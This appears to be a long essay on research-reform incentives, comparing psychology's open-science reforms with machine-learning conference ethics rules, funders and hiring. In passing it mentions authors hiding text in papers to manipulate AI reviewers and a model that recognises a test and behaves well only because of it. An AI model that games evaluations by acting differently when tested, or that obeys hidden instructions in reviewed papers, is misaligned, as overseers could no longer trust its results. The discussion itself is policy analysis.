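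| Grounds for rejection include | Serious ethical problems, in extreme cases; broken anonymity | Serious ethical problems, in extreme cases; hidden text meant to manipulate AI reviewers | Broken anonymity; undisclosed heavy use of AI |

ICML lets authors whose work raises only familiar issues copy a ready-made sentence saying that the work has potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". It warns them that their use of the sentence will be apparent if a reviewer later flags the paper. Few rules would be easier to satisfy in form only. A psychology journal's data-sharing rule would be almost as easy to satisfy if the journal gave authors a sentence to copy for declining to share their data.

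ICML's *Research Ethics* tells authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly connected with their methods or applications. They don't have to cover speculative misuse of general-purpose methods comprehensively. This limit is sensible for a paper on faster optimisation, but it also gives researchers who build general-purpose models some room to say little about risks.

NeurIPS's written rules go further. Under its code of ethics, authors should consider foreseeable misuse and release high-risk models with safeguards, such as conditions on who may use them. If a paper omits a needed discussion of harmful uses, a reviewer can raise this with the area chair, who may ask for a revision or reject the paper. But none of the three conferences requires authors to test a model for misuse before they release it.

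The ethics statement was optional at ICLR 2026, according to the conference's guide for authors. For ICLR 2027, whose papers were due in September 2026, the conference added a compulsory statement on the use of AI but left the ethics statement optional.

Conferences can enforce their rules strictly when they choose to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because authors serving as reviewers had broken the rules on using language models in reviews. ICLR (2026) treated misuse of language models as a breach of its code of ethics, and checked for reviews probably written by a model and for references to nonexistent papers. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allows the conference to reject all of an author's papers if one contains hidden instructions to an AI reviewer, even if some co-authors did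 not know about them.

These offences threaten the review process itself, and they leave evidence that organisers can search for across thousands of papers. They can't search this way for a missing or careless misuse test. *Psychological Science* had a similar problem with errors in its articles and solved it by having someone rerun every analysis, which takes far more work per paper than looking up a reference.

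### What authors did after an ethics flag

In September 2026, Nishi and colleagues published a study of whether ethics flags change research. They used ICLR because it publishes all its submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers. They collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with an ethics flag. The public record had no flags for 2021. The number of flagged submissions rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026.

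Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. The team searched a database of scholarly works for later versions. Because authors often retitle a paper before resubmitting it, the team searched by authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the abstracts as well as by title. The search produced 6,618 candidates. The team kept the 601 best matches, read each alongside the original paper, and confirmed 446 as resubmissions of the same project.

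For each pair, they found the concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions, and put the resubmission into one of five categories.

| What changed in response to the concern | Resubmissions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as limitations or discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
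| Mainly procedures, such as consent, oversight or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data, models or evaluations | 5 | 1% |

Authors left the flagged methods and procedures unchanged in 83% of cases. In the other 17%, they made changes such as removing people's identifiers from data, obtaining ethical approval or adding a safety evaluation.

Not all of the 83% of cases where the method stayed the same are failures. Some flags are mistaken, and others need only an added sentence, for instance when the authors had ethical approval and forgot to mention it. The team read the full review histories of 25 papers, chosen to cover different situations, and in six of them the authors had already been following the practice in question. The team also didn't compare ethics flags with technical criticism. If authors also ignore most requests for new experiments after a rejection, the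 problem lies with peer review in general and has little to do with ethics. On the other hand, the 17% may include authors who changed their methods for unrelated reasons.

The study's largest gap is that it followed only 446 of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers (24%). Some of the others may have had no later version that the search could find, and some authors may have abandoned a project because of the flag, which would be the strongest effect a flag could have. The share who changed or dropped their research was 4% (76 of 1,857) if none of the untraced authors responded to the flag, and 80% if they all did. Both extremes are implausible, but the study's data cannot narrow the range much. Authors rejected in 2026 had also had only months to redo their work, and 44% of all the flags came from that year.

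The study also leaves out the other 641 flagged papers, most of which ICLR presumably accepted. Those papers may have changed more, because they still needed the conference's approval.

The team invited 25 authors to interviews about why they had made their changes, and three agreed. One described the resubmission as "mostly similar", with an extra table and more metrics, and thought reviews mostly served to filter out papers. Another accepted several ethical criticisms as fair but regarded the central one as a matter of presentation. That author's group cut the disputed part, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists, and recruited 5,000 participants for another round of labelling. The third rewrote the introduction and abstract, left the methods essentially alone, and compared peer review to a coin flip. All three treated review as something done to a paper after the research is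 over, though three volunteers cannot represent the field.

### Why concessions lapse

In the 25 review histories, authors often answered ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it, but left the concession out of the next version. Nishi and colleagues attribute this to when reviewers have influence. Reviewers can still change their scores during the discussion period, so promising a change may help the paper. Once the conference rejects it, those reviewers have no further say, but keeping the promise takes as much work as before.

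After a rejection, r in the adoption condition drops to the chance that new reviewers will raise the same concern, multiplied by the damage this would do. Usually only one of the three to five original reviewers raised it. Suppose the next conference assigns three reviewers, and each has a one in four chance of noticing the problem and raising it. The chance that at least one of them raises it would be 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%, so an author who does nothing would have about a 42% chance of hearing no more about it.

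Reviewers often disagree. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) found that two NeurIPS committees judging the same papers in 2021 reached different decisions on 23% of them. NeurIPS also tells reviewers not to look for a resubmitted paper's earlier reviews, since these could reveal who wrote it.

Nishi and colleagues propose that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit, and say whether they changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then review the issue without telling the ordinary reviewers the earlier verdict. This would restore some of r, but only at conferences that adopt the rule. It would also burden authors whose work was wrongly flagged, and reviewers may hesitate to raise a flag if they know authors will have to disclose it when they resubmit.

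Conferences could also attach ethics requirements to acceptance, since they lose their power over authors once a paper is accepted. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*, the 2021 conference accepted seven papers on condition that the authors answered questions or met requirements from the ethics review. *Psychological Science* uses conditional acceptance in the same way. However, conditional acceptance works only for papers a conference wants to publish.

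Earlier review would help with the rest. By the time authors submit a paper to a conference, they have usually collected the data and trained the model. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) makes this objection to conference rules in general, and Nishi and colleagues propose a compulsory ethics submission at an early stage. Psychology's registered reports already involve reviewers at that stage, but they promise authors publication in return. An early ethics check without such a promise would only add to c.

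### Disclosure duties in computer security

Computer-security researchers have dealt with dangerous findings for longer, because a paper that explains how to break into a system can help criminals do it. Their main answer is coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell a product's maker about a flaw and allow time to fix it before publishing. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading conference in the field, has told authors that 45 to 90 days' notice is generally appropriate. It expects authors to explain in the paper what they have done or will do about the vulnerabilities they found. USENIX Security, also a leading conference, has required a discussion of ethics in every submission since its 2025 meeting.

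A public failure put pressure on this field too. Researchers at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the volunteers who maintain Linux to see whether they would notice. The IEEE symposium accepted the paper for 2021. When the experiment became widely known, a leading Linux developer barred the university from contributing, and the researchers withdrew the paper. The university's ethics board had decided the study was not research on people, so a conference could not rely on existing boards to catch such cases.

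NeurIPS has a similar rule, a single sentence that requires authors who expose a vulnerability to follow the system owner's disclosure procedures. Security conferences have made the requirement more specific. It is harder to satisfy with a token effort than an impact statement requirement is, because the system's owner can confirm whether and when it received a report. The closest parallel in psychology is a rule that authors post their data where an editor can open the file.

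Machine-learning conferences could adopt the same duty for researchers who find a way around a commercial model's safeguards, since the company can repair the model. The duty fits a newly released model less well. If a university group lets anyone download its model, it cannot recall the copies after someone finds a dangerous use for them. The group has to take precautions before release, when there is no outside company to notify.

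### A proposal for safety claims

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (May 2026), Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues proposed a stricter rule for evidence. They object that the most consequential claims, such as that a model is safe enough to release, often come with the least evidence that outsiders can check, at a time when AI companies' transparency scores have fallen.

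The rule would cover safety claims about highly capable general-purpose models. A model would qualify if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, or if the paper reported any test for certain dangerous abilities, including help with weapons of mass destruction and autonomous cyberattacks. A paper would make a safety claim if it concluded from a test score that the model was below a danger threshold or adequately safeguarded, but not if it only reported the score.

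Authors would list every such claim and state the model version they tested, the setting and the uncertainty. They would then choose a level of disclosure for each claim.

| Level | When it applies | What authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no material risk | Test prompts, code, scoring rules and model version | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
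| Controlled | Publication would be risky, but confidential review is possible | The full material to approved reviewers, and a summary to the public | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only, never a case for release |

In an invented example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a paper claims that a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts. A confidential panel examines the prompts and finds the claim adequately supported, but notes that the automatic judge disagreed with human judges on about 8% of a sample, and that nobody tested the model as an agent. The paper's result on a public benchmark goes into the public level. Its report of 90 days of use without an escalation in incidents is restricted, so it can serve only as background.

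In the first year, NeurIPS would add five questions to its checklist. In the second, a panel of five to seven people would try confidential review on at most five papers, using the secure facilities of government AI safety institutes and similar bodies. From the third year, accepted papers would carry labels similar to journal badges, and authors who claimed secrecy in bad faith could have their papers rejected. *Psychological Science* also checks results before publication and grants exemptions from sharing, but it doesn't weaken an article's conclusions based on how much the authors withheld.

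Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections. They reply to the worry that dangerous material cannot be public by saying that it can be reviewed confidentially without being published, as patients' records are. They would protect the panel from capture and leaks with fixed terms, conflict-of-interest rules and logs of who had seen what. They concede that a laboratory test may not predict behaviour in use, and would have authors limit their claims accordingly. These answers are reasonable, although five papers a year is a very small start, and the most dangerous topics would be the first to exceed the full panel's capacity because they would all need its review.

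The other two objections are that AI companies do not need NeurIPS and that stricter rules would drive them away. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the legitimacy of peer review and already share some evidence with outsiders. But their example of the problem is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which came with a company report, a risk assessment with redacted sections, and evaluations by outside institutes. NeurIPS has no power over such documents. A company could avoid the rule by publishing its safety claim on its website and submitting a paper on a different topic to the conference.

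They also barely address tests that are reproducible but wrong, for instance because the model recognises the test and behaves well as a result. Open materials would help critics spot a bad test, but the first-year check would mainly confirm that the list of claims was present and coherent.

The proposal would also create more work for groups that test their models for dangerous abilities than for groups that don't. Reporting such a test can bring even a small general-purpose model under the rule, and listing the claims could then take several hours. A group that never ran a test could leave the new section almost blank. In the adoption condition, the proposal raises c for researchers who look for danger without raising r for those who don't. NeurIPS could avoid this by also asking every author who releases a capable model whether they tested it for misuse and, if not, why not.

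## Funders, governments and shared tools

Funders deal with researchers before they collect data or train a model, so funders can ask for a precaution early and pay for it. In psychology, reform money paid for tools that made new practices easier, which lowers c in the adoption condition. It also paid for work that doesn't advance researchers' careers, such as replication. Some funders attached conditions to their grants, which raises r.

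### A free platform

The Open Science Framework (OSF) began as a grant proposal that failed in 2007. Some reviewers thought it naive because researchers did not want to share. In the Center for Open Science's *OSF Changes*, Nosek recalls that Jeff Spies revived the idea in 2011 as a dissertation project and that Nosek's laboratory paid for it until 2013. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, a private philanthropy, then paid to launch the Center.

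To win over researchers, the platform's designers let them work in private, which they expected to attract people who wanted free storage, and put a button on every page for making the work public later. They also let users preregister whatever they wanted, because nobody yet knew what a good plan should contain. Laboratories learned what they had forgotten to write down and what was a waste of time, and the Center turned those lessons into templates.

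By 2026 the OSF had more than a million registered users, almost 300,000 registrations and 400,000 public projects, from all disciplines. Yet 63% of projects had never been public, and almost 200,000 people had used the site only for private storage. Some of those projects were unfinished or held confidential data. Still, making a project public takes only a click, so the effort of uploading files cannot have been the main obstacle. The work of preparing data and the fear of exposing mistakes probably mattered more.

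Journals were tightening their rules in the same years, so it is hard to say how much of psychology's change the platform caused. The platform was probably necessary for much of the growth in preregistration, since before the reform psychologists had few places to register studies other than clinical trials.

### Paying for replications

Replication takes months and rarely helps a career, so somebody has to pay for it. The Arnold Foundation gave the Center for Open Science about $1.05 million in 2017 for replications in cancer biology alone, according to the Center's *Our Sponsors*. The foundation also funded $1,000 prizes for researchers who preregistered a study and later published it.

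DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded the largest project because it wanted something like a credit score for science, which officials could use to judge whether a finding was solid enough to base a policy on. Its SCORE programme began in 2019 and eventually involved 865 researchers, as the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports. The Center's share of the funding for 2019 was about $2.6 million. The replications, about half of which succeeded, were meant to provide data for training and testing the scoring systems. Those systems never became reliable, and the replications proved more useful.

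In the Netherlands, the national research council NWO set aside €3 million for a replication pilot in three rounds. In one round, nine projects shared €1 million, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam. They included tests of whether e-cigarettes lead young people to smoke and whether pupil size reveals interest. In December 2025 the national programme Open Science NL awarded 27 more replication grants worth €5.2 million in total, or roughly €190,000 each, according to VU Amsterdam's *Open Science NL grants for open science infrastructure and replication studies* (2025). A separate round gave €35 million to 45 infrastructure projects.

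This money reliably buys replications, but it is doubtful whether it makes replication a norm, because a researcher who repeats a study for a grant may stop when the grant ends. Zimmer (2026) reports in the *New York Times* that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) plans to fund replications of key ideas and start a journal for them. Jeremy Berg, a former director of one of its institutes, called the plans "painfully naïve". He argued that they would need expensive, long-term commitments, and that a new place to publish would not make universities value replications when they hire.

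Machine-learning researchers face the same obstacle. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recently repeated an AI study and could not match its results, and a journal rejected her paper for lack of novelty. A grant to cover her costs would not have changed that decision.

### Conditions on grants

Funders' most obvious power is to refuse to pay, and many have not used it. In *Funders' data-sharing policies in therapeutic research*, Gaba, Siebert and colleagues (2020) looked up the policies of 78 non-commercial funders of clinical trials. Thirty had a policy on data sharing, and 18 of those made sharing mandatory. Fifteen mentioned penalties, 13 offered to cover the cost, and none offered a reward.

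The team then drew a random sample of 100 registered trials paid for by funders with a policy. Of these, 77 had a data-sharing statement in the registry, which could say that data would not be shared, and only 12 stated an intention to share. The NIH had funded 61 of the 100 trials, and Gaba and colleagues classed its policy at the time as encouragement. The low rate is therefore better evidence about weak policies than about whether mandates produce compliance in form only.

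An actual requirement to publish data worked better, but not well. *A funder-imposed data publication requirement seldom inspired data sharing* describes an attempt to recover data from 315 projects whose funder had required researchers to make it public. The team recovered 26%. One of the researchers explained on an LSE blog that the projects came from the environmental sciences and spanned 20 years. Some of the data may therefore have been lost.

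*Who Funds Open Data Sharing?* (Lawrimore, Li and colleagues, 2026) used software to search 951,949 biomedical articles for statements that the data were openly available. The software found them in 8.7% of all articles and in 11.7% of those with an identifiable funder. The best rates among large funders were 20–24%, while the top journals reached 70–86%. The software misses more than a third of these statements, so the true rates of declared sharing are higher, but a statement does not guarantee that the data are usable.

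The leading journals publish genomics and structural biology, where sharing is routine, while a large funder pays for research across many fields, so the study can't show that journals are three or four times as effective as funders. The difference does fit the fact that a journal sees the manuscript and can withhold publication, whereas a funder has usually spent the money by the time an article appears.

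Funders have done better with open access, the rule that the resulting paper must be free to read. Physics Today's *Funding agencies punish researchers who don’t comply with open-access policy* (2014) reports that the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, withheld 63 grant payments in a year and that compliance rose. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory cites a later analysis of 12 agencies that found compliance of about 90% for papers funded by Wellcome and the NIH, but as low as 23% for another funder. Open access is easy to enforce because an official can check it in a minute and the author loses little by obeying.

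As with ethics flags, the penalty r also depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose that a funder would withhold the last $20,000 of a grant from anyone who hid their data, but checked only one project in 20. The expected penalty would be $1,000, which is less than most laboratories would spend on preparing a complicated dataset. If the funder checked every project, the expected penalty would be $20,000. (The figures are invented.)

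Of the three uses of money, attaching conditions without checking compliance has the weakest record. Tools attracted a million users and replication grants produced replications, but data-sharing policies mostly produced statements. These policies may also be losing researchers' support. Times Higher Education's *Open data mandates losing support among researchers* reports a survey in which 81% strongly supported openness in principle, but 69% felt they got too little credit for sharing data.

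### Who pays for the platform

The amounts that the Center for Open Science lists for 2013–2019 add up to about $41 million. The Arnold Foundation and its successor, Arnold Ventures, gave about $26 million of that, or 63%. Their share fell from 78% in 2016 to about a third in 2019, when DARPA gave more than they did. Flu Lab, another private funder, later gave $18 million over five years, according to the Center's *COS Receives $18M Award from Flu Lab to Improve Biomedical Research Culture*.

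The Center no longer depended on one patron, but it still needed grants. According to the Center for Open Science's *OSF's Next Chapter*, the OSF in its full form cost $4–5 million a year, about half of the Center's budget, and earned income covered only about 10% of that. Nosek hoped that a US National Science Foundation (NSF) programme would close the gap for five years, but the Center was a finalist twice and lost both times. The site also grew more expensive to run, partly because spammers used it to share pirated films and advertise health supplements.

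In 2026 the Center gave up the broad version. Since 16 November nobody has been able to create a new project, and existing ones become read-only in February 2027, according to the Center for Open Science's *OSF Projects Transition*. Preregistrations and preprints will continue, and researchers can take their data to other free repositories, which have improved a great deal since 2012. But many laboratories have to rebuild their routines, so c in the adoption condition goes back up for them.

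The OSF is not the only such service in trouble. Knowledge Futures' *Not Enough* (2025) announced that a funding gap had forced the organization to cut staff, pause a hosted publishing service and retire an older one, even though it had met its revenue targets. Funders like to pay for new tools, but someone also has to keep paying for them more than a decade after launch.

### The "gold standard" order

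A government can create a different kind of dependence by taking over the reformers' language. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, which cited the reproducibility crisis as a reason for public distrust. It defined gold-standard science by nine properties, several of which came directly from the reform movement, including reproducibility, transparency and the acceptance of negative results.

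The order's binding rules cover how federal employees and, where practicable, contractors produce and use science. They don't apply directly to a university psychologist with a federal grant. Each agency head must name a senior appointee, defined as a presidential appointee or non-career executive, to run the process for judging alleged violations. The appointee can have scientific information corrected and refer employees for discipline. The order allows senior appointees to consult scientists when they set up the process but does not require it.

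Within a week, the Center rejected the order. The Center for Open Science's *COS Statement on “Restoring Gold Standard Science” Executive Order* (2025) makes three main objections:

- Hardly any single study has all nine properties, so an official could use the list to dismiss almost any finding.
- The order sets no standard for evidence that isn't scientific, which leaves ideology free to fill the gap.
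- Political appointees would decide which research met the standard, a job that belongs to the scientific community.

The first objection is somewhat overstated. The order also directs agencies to weigh each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance, which is roughly what the Center wants, and its definition of misconduct excludes honest error. The objection to the enforcers is much harder to answer. A vague standard does little harm if the enforcers are impartial, but nothing in the order ensures that they will be.

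Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, defended the order in the journal *Science*. He argued, as Taylor (2025) reports in *Ruse or Reform?*, that people appointed to represent the public should help direct publicly funded research, and that democratic government needs protection from "the excessive influence of the scientific establishment". He accused critics of caring more about policy outcomes than about rigour, but did not directly address their complaints about enforcement. The National Association of Scholars welcomed the federal government's backing for reproducible research in *NAS Endorses "Restoring Gold Standard Science" Executive Order*.

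Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, thought it was logical to fear misuse, but argued that scientists had made the order possible by responding slowly and defensively to criticism.

The order's effects are disputed. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) found that agencies' plans for carrying it out mostly built on existing work. Gehrke and Pacenza (2026), in *A Year in, the Trump Administration is Exercising “Gold Standard” Suppression*, contend that agencies have since cited the order to remove scientific information from public view. They work for a group that monitors such removals, so they are well placed to notice them, but they are also committed critics.

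Safety advocates in machine learning have reason to study this episode. If a law required developers to prove a model "safe" without saying how, no developer could fully comply, and officials would have the same freedom to choose whom to stop. A narrower rule, such as one requiring developers to run a named test and publish the result, would be harder to abuse.

### Money and tools for AI safety

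Machine learning already has funders for safety research, the best known being Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its money has come mostly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million in five months, more than the Arnold Foundation gave the Center in seven years. Safety research also relies on one fortune, much as the Center did.

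The UK's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. The project offered grants of up to £1 million and access to computing power. Its backers included Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, so some of the money for independent research came from companies with a stake in the results.

The institute also provides the closest equivalent to the OSF for testing. Inspect, which it released as free software in May 2024, divides an evaluation into a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to the model, and a method of scoring the answers. A researcher can write a test once and run it on models from different developers, and another team can rerun it. This lowers c for misuse testing and helps with standards of evidence. But as the OSF's private projects suggest, a tool can make a test easy to run without giving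 anyone a reason to run it or to publish a bad result.

Computing is the larger expense. OpenAI's programme for outside researchers has offered credits of up to $1,000, and some small replications would cost more. Such credits help, but they also let the company decide who can study its models cheaply.

Nearly all of this money goes to people who already work on safety, so it does little to change what the university group with the protein-designing model does before release. To change that, the funders of ordinary machine-learning research would have to ask for safety practices. No major general funder appears to require misuse testing as a routine condition of its grants. The EU's Horizon Europe programme comes closest. It makes applicants assess the ethical issues in their projects, including those that AI raises, and its reviewers can write requirements into the grant agreement, but it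 does not require everyone who releases a capable model to test it first.

Stanford University has tried a stricter version on a small scale. Under its Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein, Levi and colleagues described in 2021, researchers could not receive money from a university AI programme until they had discussed their project's risks to society with a panel. The panel handled 41 proposals in the first year. Of the researchers who responded to a survey, 58% felt the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

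These are the researchers' own accounts, and people who have just received a grant may describe the process favorably. Nobody compared their projects with similar ones that skipped the review. Even so, the result is more encouraging than the record of ethics flags at ICLR, where most of the traced resubmissions kept the disputed methods and procedures. The Stanford researchers had not yet built anything, so they could easily change their plans, and the university had not yet released the money.

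### How far the money reaches

| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Arnold Foundation and Arnold Ventures, to the Center for Open Science | $26 million | 2013–2019 |
| Dutch replication grants | €5.2 million | one round, 2025 |
| Coefficient Giving's call for safety research | about $40 million, planned | five months of 2025 |
| UK Alignment Project | £15 million | at launch, 2025 |
| Alphabet's capital investment | about $91 billion | 2025 |

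Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent more than $10 million an hour on capital investment in 2025, so Coefficient Giving's whole call equalled about four hours of that spending. Most of Alphabet's investment went into data centres and equipment, so the figure is a poor measure of its research spending. But the comparison shows that no philanthropist can change a large developer's behaviour by offering or withholding a grant, which means the r that a funder can impose on such a company is close to zero.

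University groups, by contrast, need grants and usually lack the computing to train a large model by themselves. A funder that supplies the computing could pay for a misuse test in the same budget and withhold the final instalment until the group files the results. An official can check filed results before the grant is fully paid, which isn't possible with a promise to share data.

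## Hiring, prestige and citations

Many reformers regard career rewards as the most fundamental way to change research practice, because hiring decisions affect who will still be doing research in twenty years and whose students will succeed them. A journal rule applies only to one article, and a grant condition ends with the grant. *Gaps between Open Science activities and actual recognition systems* describes the usual way of judging researchers, by impact factors, citations and publication counts, as one of the most significant obstacles to open practices.

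Career rewards seem to have changed least. Thousands of committees each fill a few posts a year, and no editor or funder can change how they all hire at once. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, add that such a change needs large-scale coordination and often puts whoever goes first at a disadvantage. Meanwhile, the old standard of publication counts became harder to meet. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*, cite a study in which newly hired cognitive psychologists in Canada averaged 10 publications in 2006–2011 and 28 by 2016.

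### How selection spreads poor methods

Smaldino and McElreath asked whether career incentives could ruin a discipline's methods even if every researcher were honest. Natural selection needs only variation, inheritance, and some effect of the variation on success. Laboratories vary in how carefully they work. Students learn their habits from supervisors, and other researchers copy laboratories that do well. Researchers whose habits produce more publications get more jobs, so more students learn those habits, even if nobody cheats or notices what is happening.

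The two researchers simulated 100 laboratories. In each round, a laboratory may test a new hypothesis, which has a 10% chance of being true. It detects a true hypothesis with probability W, and wrongly finds support for a false one with probability

W / (1 + (1 − W)·e).

Here e is the effort the laboratory puts into good methods, on a scale from 1 to 100. Effort takes time, so the chance of starting a study in a given round is 1 − 0.2·log₁₀(e). Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. With W held at 0.8, these formulas give the following results.

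| Effort | False hypotheses that appear true | Studies per 100 rounds | Publications per 100 rounds | Publications that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 62 | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 76 | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 100 | 68 | 88% |

After each round, an old laboratory closes. The program then draws ten laboratories at random, and the one with the most accumulated credit founds a new laboratory, which copies its founder's methods with small random changes. All the laboratories began at an effort of 75. As expected from the table, effort fell and false findings filled the literature.

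The least careful laboratory publishes more true findings than the most careful one, about 8 per 100 rounds compared with 5, because it runs more studies and effort doesn't affect W. But it also publishes 60 false findings, and readers can't tell which are true.

Smaldino and McElreath then added replication to their model, on terms that strongly favoured it. Journals published every replication, each worth half as much as a new finding, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Effort still collapsed, though more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications. Careful laboratories could score higher on average, but the highest scores went to careless laboratories that escaped detection by luck, and only the top scorers passed on their methods.

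*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) repeated this work with a new simulation, which the programmer wrote from the published description without first looking at the original code. It reproduced four of the five figures. The fifth differed because a coding error in the original had stopped laboratories from using their own replication rates. In the corrected version, replication spreads until it makes up nearly all research, and then declines.

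The rewards explain this surge. A careful laboratory gets a positive result from only 12.5% of its new hypotheses, so a new study earns it 0.125 of a publication on average, while a replication always earns it 0.5. Laboratories therefore turn to replication, especially quick, careless replication. Once effort is low enough, 68% of new hypotheses yield a positive result, and a new study earns more than a replication. Smaldino and McElreath (2023) corrected the original article, but its conclusions still held. Rewarding replications of AI safety papers by number could produce a similar rush of hasty ones.

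A simulation can show that a process is possible, but not that it happened. For evidence from real research, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences between 1960 and 2011. The average chance of detecting a small effect was 24%, with no sign of improvement over time. That fits the theory, but psychologists' samples have become much larger since, even though hiring committees seem to have changed little. Other pressures, such as journal rules, can apparently outweigh selection by publication count, at least for a decade.

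Students also seem to inherit their supervisors' habits less strongly in practice than in the simulation. *Biomedical supervisors' role modeling of open science practices* compared 211 doctoral candidates with their supervisors at four Dutch university medical centres. The correlation between candidates and supervisors was 0.24 for open-access publishing and about 0.2 for open data. Students who resemble their supervisors this loosely can pick up better or worse habits elsewhere.

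### Changes that could reverse it

In a later model, presented in *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020), laboratories use effort to choose better hypotheses as well as to test them carefully. In the simulations, minimal effort gave hypotheses a 1% chance of being true, and great effort raised the chance towards 25%. Good methods then survived without any replication, because a laboratory that put in less effort would choose worse hypotheses and, since it still tested them fairly strictly, would publish less.

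In Stewart and Plotkin's model, methods decayed as before when every laboratory got the better hypotheses for free. Having to work for those hypotheses protected good science, but the bad outcome remained possible, and a discipline could settle in either state depending on where it started, much as in the adoption condition. The model also uses a single quantity for the effort put into forming hypotheses and the effort put into testing them. A real laboratory can think hard about its hypotheses and then test them sloppily, which would weaken the protection.

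Smaldino and colleagues modelled the remedies that reformers were promoting. Publishing negative results reduced false findings only if they earned almost as much credit as positive ones. Better peer review could clean up the published literature, but unless it was nearly perfect, laboratories went on using poor methods, because positive results still had an advantage and productive laboratories still passed their methods on to new ones. This is a reason for caution about registered reports, which remove that advantage only for the papers that use them.

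Grants made a larger difference. When the funder chose the applicant with the most publications, methods got worse, and a pure lottery did no better in the long run. A lottery open only to laboratories that met a minimum standard worked well. In many of the simulations, excluding laboratories with false-positive rates above 30%, a lenient cutoff given the usual target of 5%, reduced the share of false findings by 60%.

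These results are somewhat optimistic, because in this version of the simulation rigour takes no extra time and the funder can see each laboratory's true error rate. If a funder can judge rigour only from the application, researchers will learn to write applications that look rigorous. In *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science*, Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues (2023) suggest a different change, which is to reward groups instead of individuals so that a researcher also gets credit for improving colleagues' work.

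### What a failed replication costs

Selection would be less of a problem if unreliable work damaged its author's standing. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy tested this in 2021 with the results of three replication projects, which covered psychology, economics, and papers in *Nature* and *Science*. According to *Pandora's Box*, they found that papers that failed to replicate had more citations than papers that replicated, and that the gap did not change after the replication results were published. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* disputes the gap and claims that citations do not predict replicability. Even if that is right, a hiring committee cannot use citation counts to judge whether a candidate's findings are true.

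In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) examined whether citations to a paper fall after a failed replication appears. Across 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate, they estimated an average decline of 14%, which grew over time. The two findings are compatible, since a paper can lose 14% of its citations and still have more than comparable papers.

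A loss of 14% is small, and few authors ever face it. Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that less than 1% of psychological research is ever replicated. If one paper in 100 gets a replication and half of the replications fail, the expected loss for a typical paper is

0.01 × 0.5 × 14% = 0.07% of its citations.

Authors may fear the embarrassment more than the lost citations. But in the simulation, a penalty worth 100 publications did not stop the decline.

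### What employers ask for

Universities could reward careful work by asking for it in job advertisements, but few do. Khan, Almoli and colleagues (2022), in *Open science failed to penetrate academic hiring practices*, read 305 advertisements for academic jobs at 91 institutions around the world and found two that explicitly mentioned open science. *Open Science Dimensionen in bildungswissenschaftlichen Stellenausschreibungen* (2026) reports that about 5% of German advertisements for jobs in educational research mentioned open science between September 2024 and February 2025. The studies cover different fields and countries, so the higher second figure doesn't establish a trend.

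Promotion rules look similar. *Do German university medical centres promote robust and transparent research?* examined 35 sets of rules for the habilitation, a qualification for professorships. Of these, 32 mentioned the number of publications, and none mentioned sharing data or code. *Ten simple rules for recognizing data and software contributions* cites a count of 57 research-intensive universities in North America, of which 37 mentioned software in their promotion guidelines but only nine mentioned data.

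Hiring committees may value open practices more than their written criteria suggest, since a committee can value an applicant's open data without having advertised for it. *What senior academics can do to support reproducible and open research* argues that open practices already help researchers publish and win grants, which would indirectly help them get jobs. But it too says that committees overlook these researchers because they give too much weight to impact factors and similar measures. Applicants also can't count on getting credit for open practices that job advertisements don't mention.

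Some of the exceptions come from psychology. In 2015 the psychology department at LMU Munich began asking applicants for a professorship how they had pursued open science and how they planned to. By January 2018 it had asked the same for five more posts, according to LMU Munich's *Professorship job ad requires open science statement (Department Psychology)* (2018). *Improving the trustworthiness, usefulness, and ethics of biomedical research* reports that researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin can apply for a €1,000 bonus for publishing a null result or a replication. The bonus is welcome, but it is worth far less than a permanent job.

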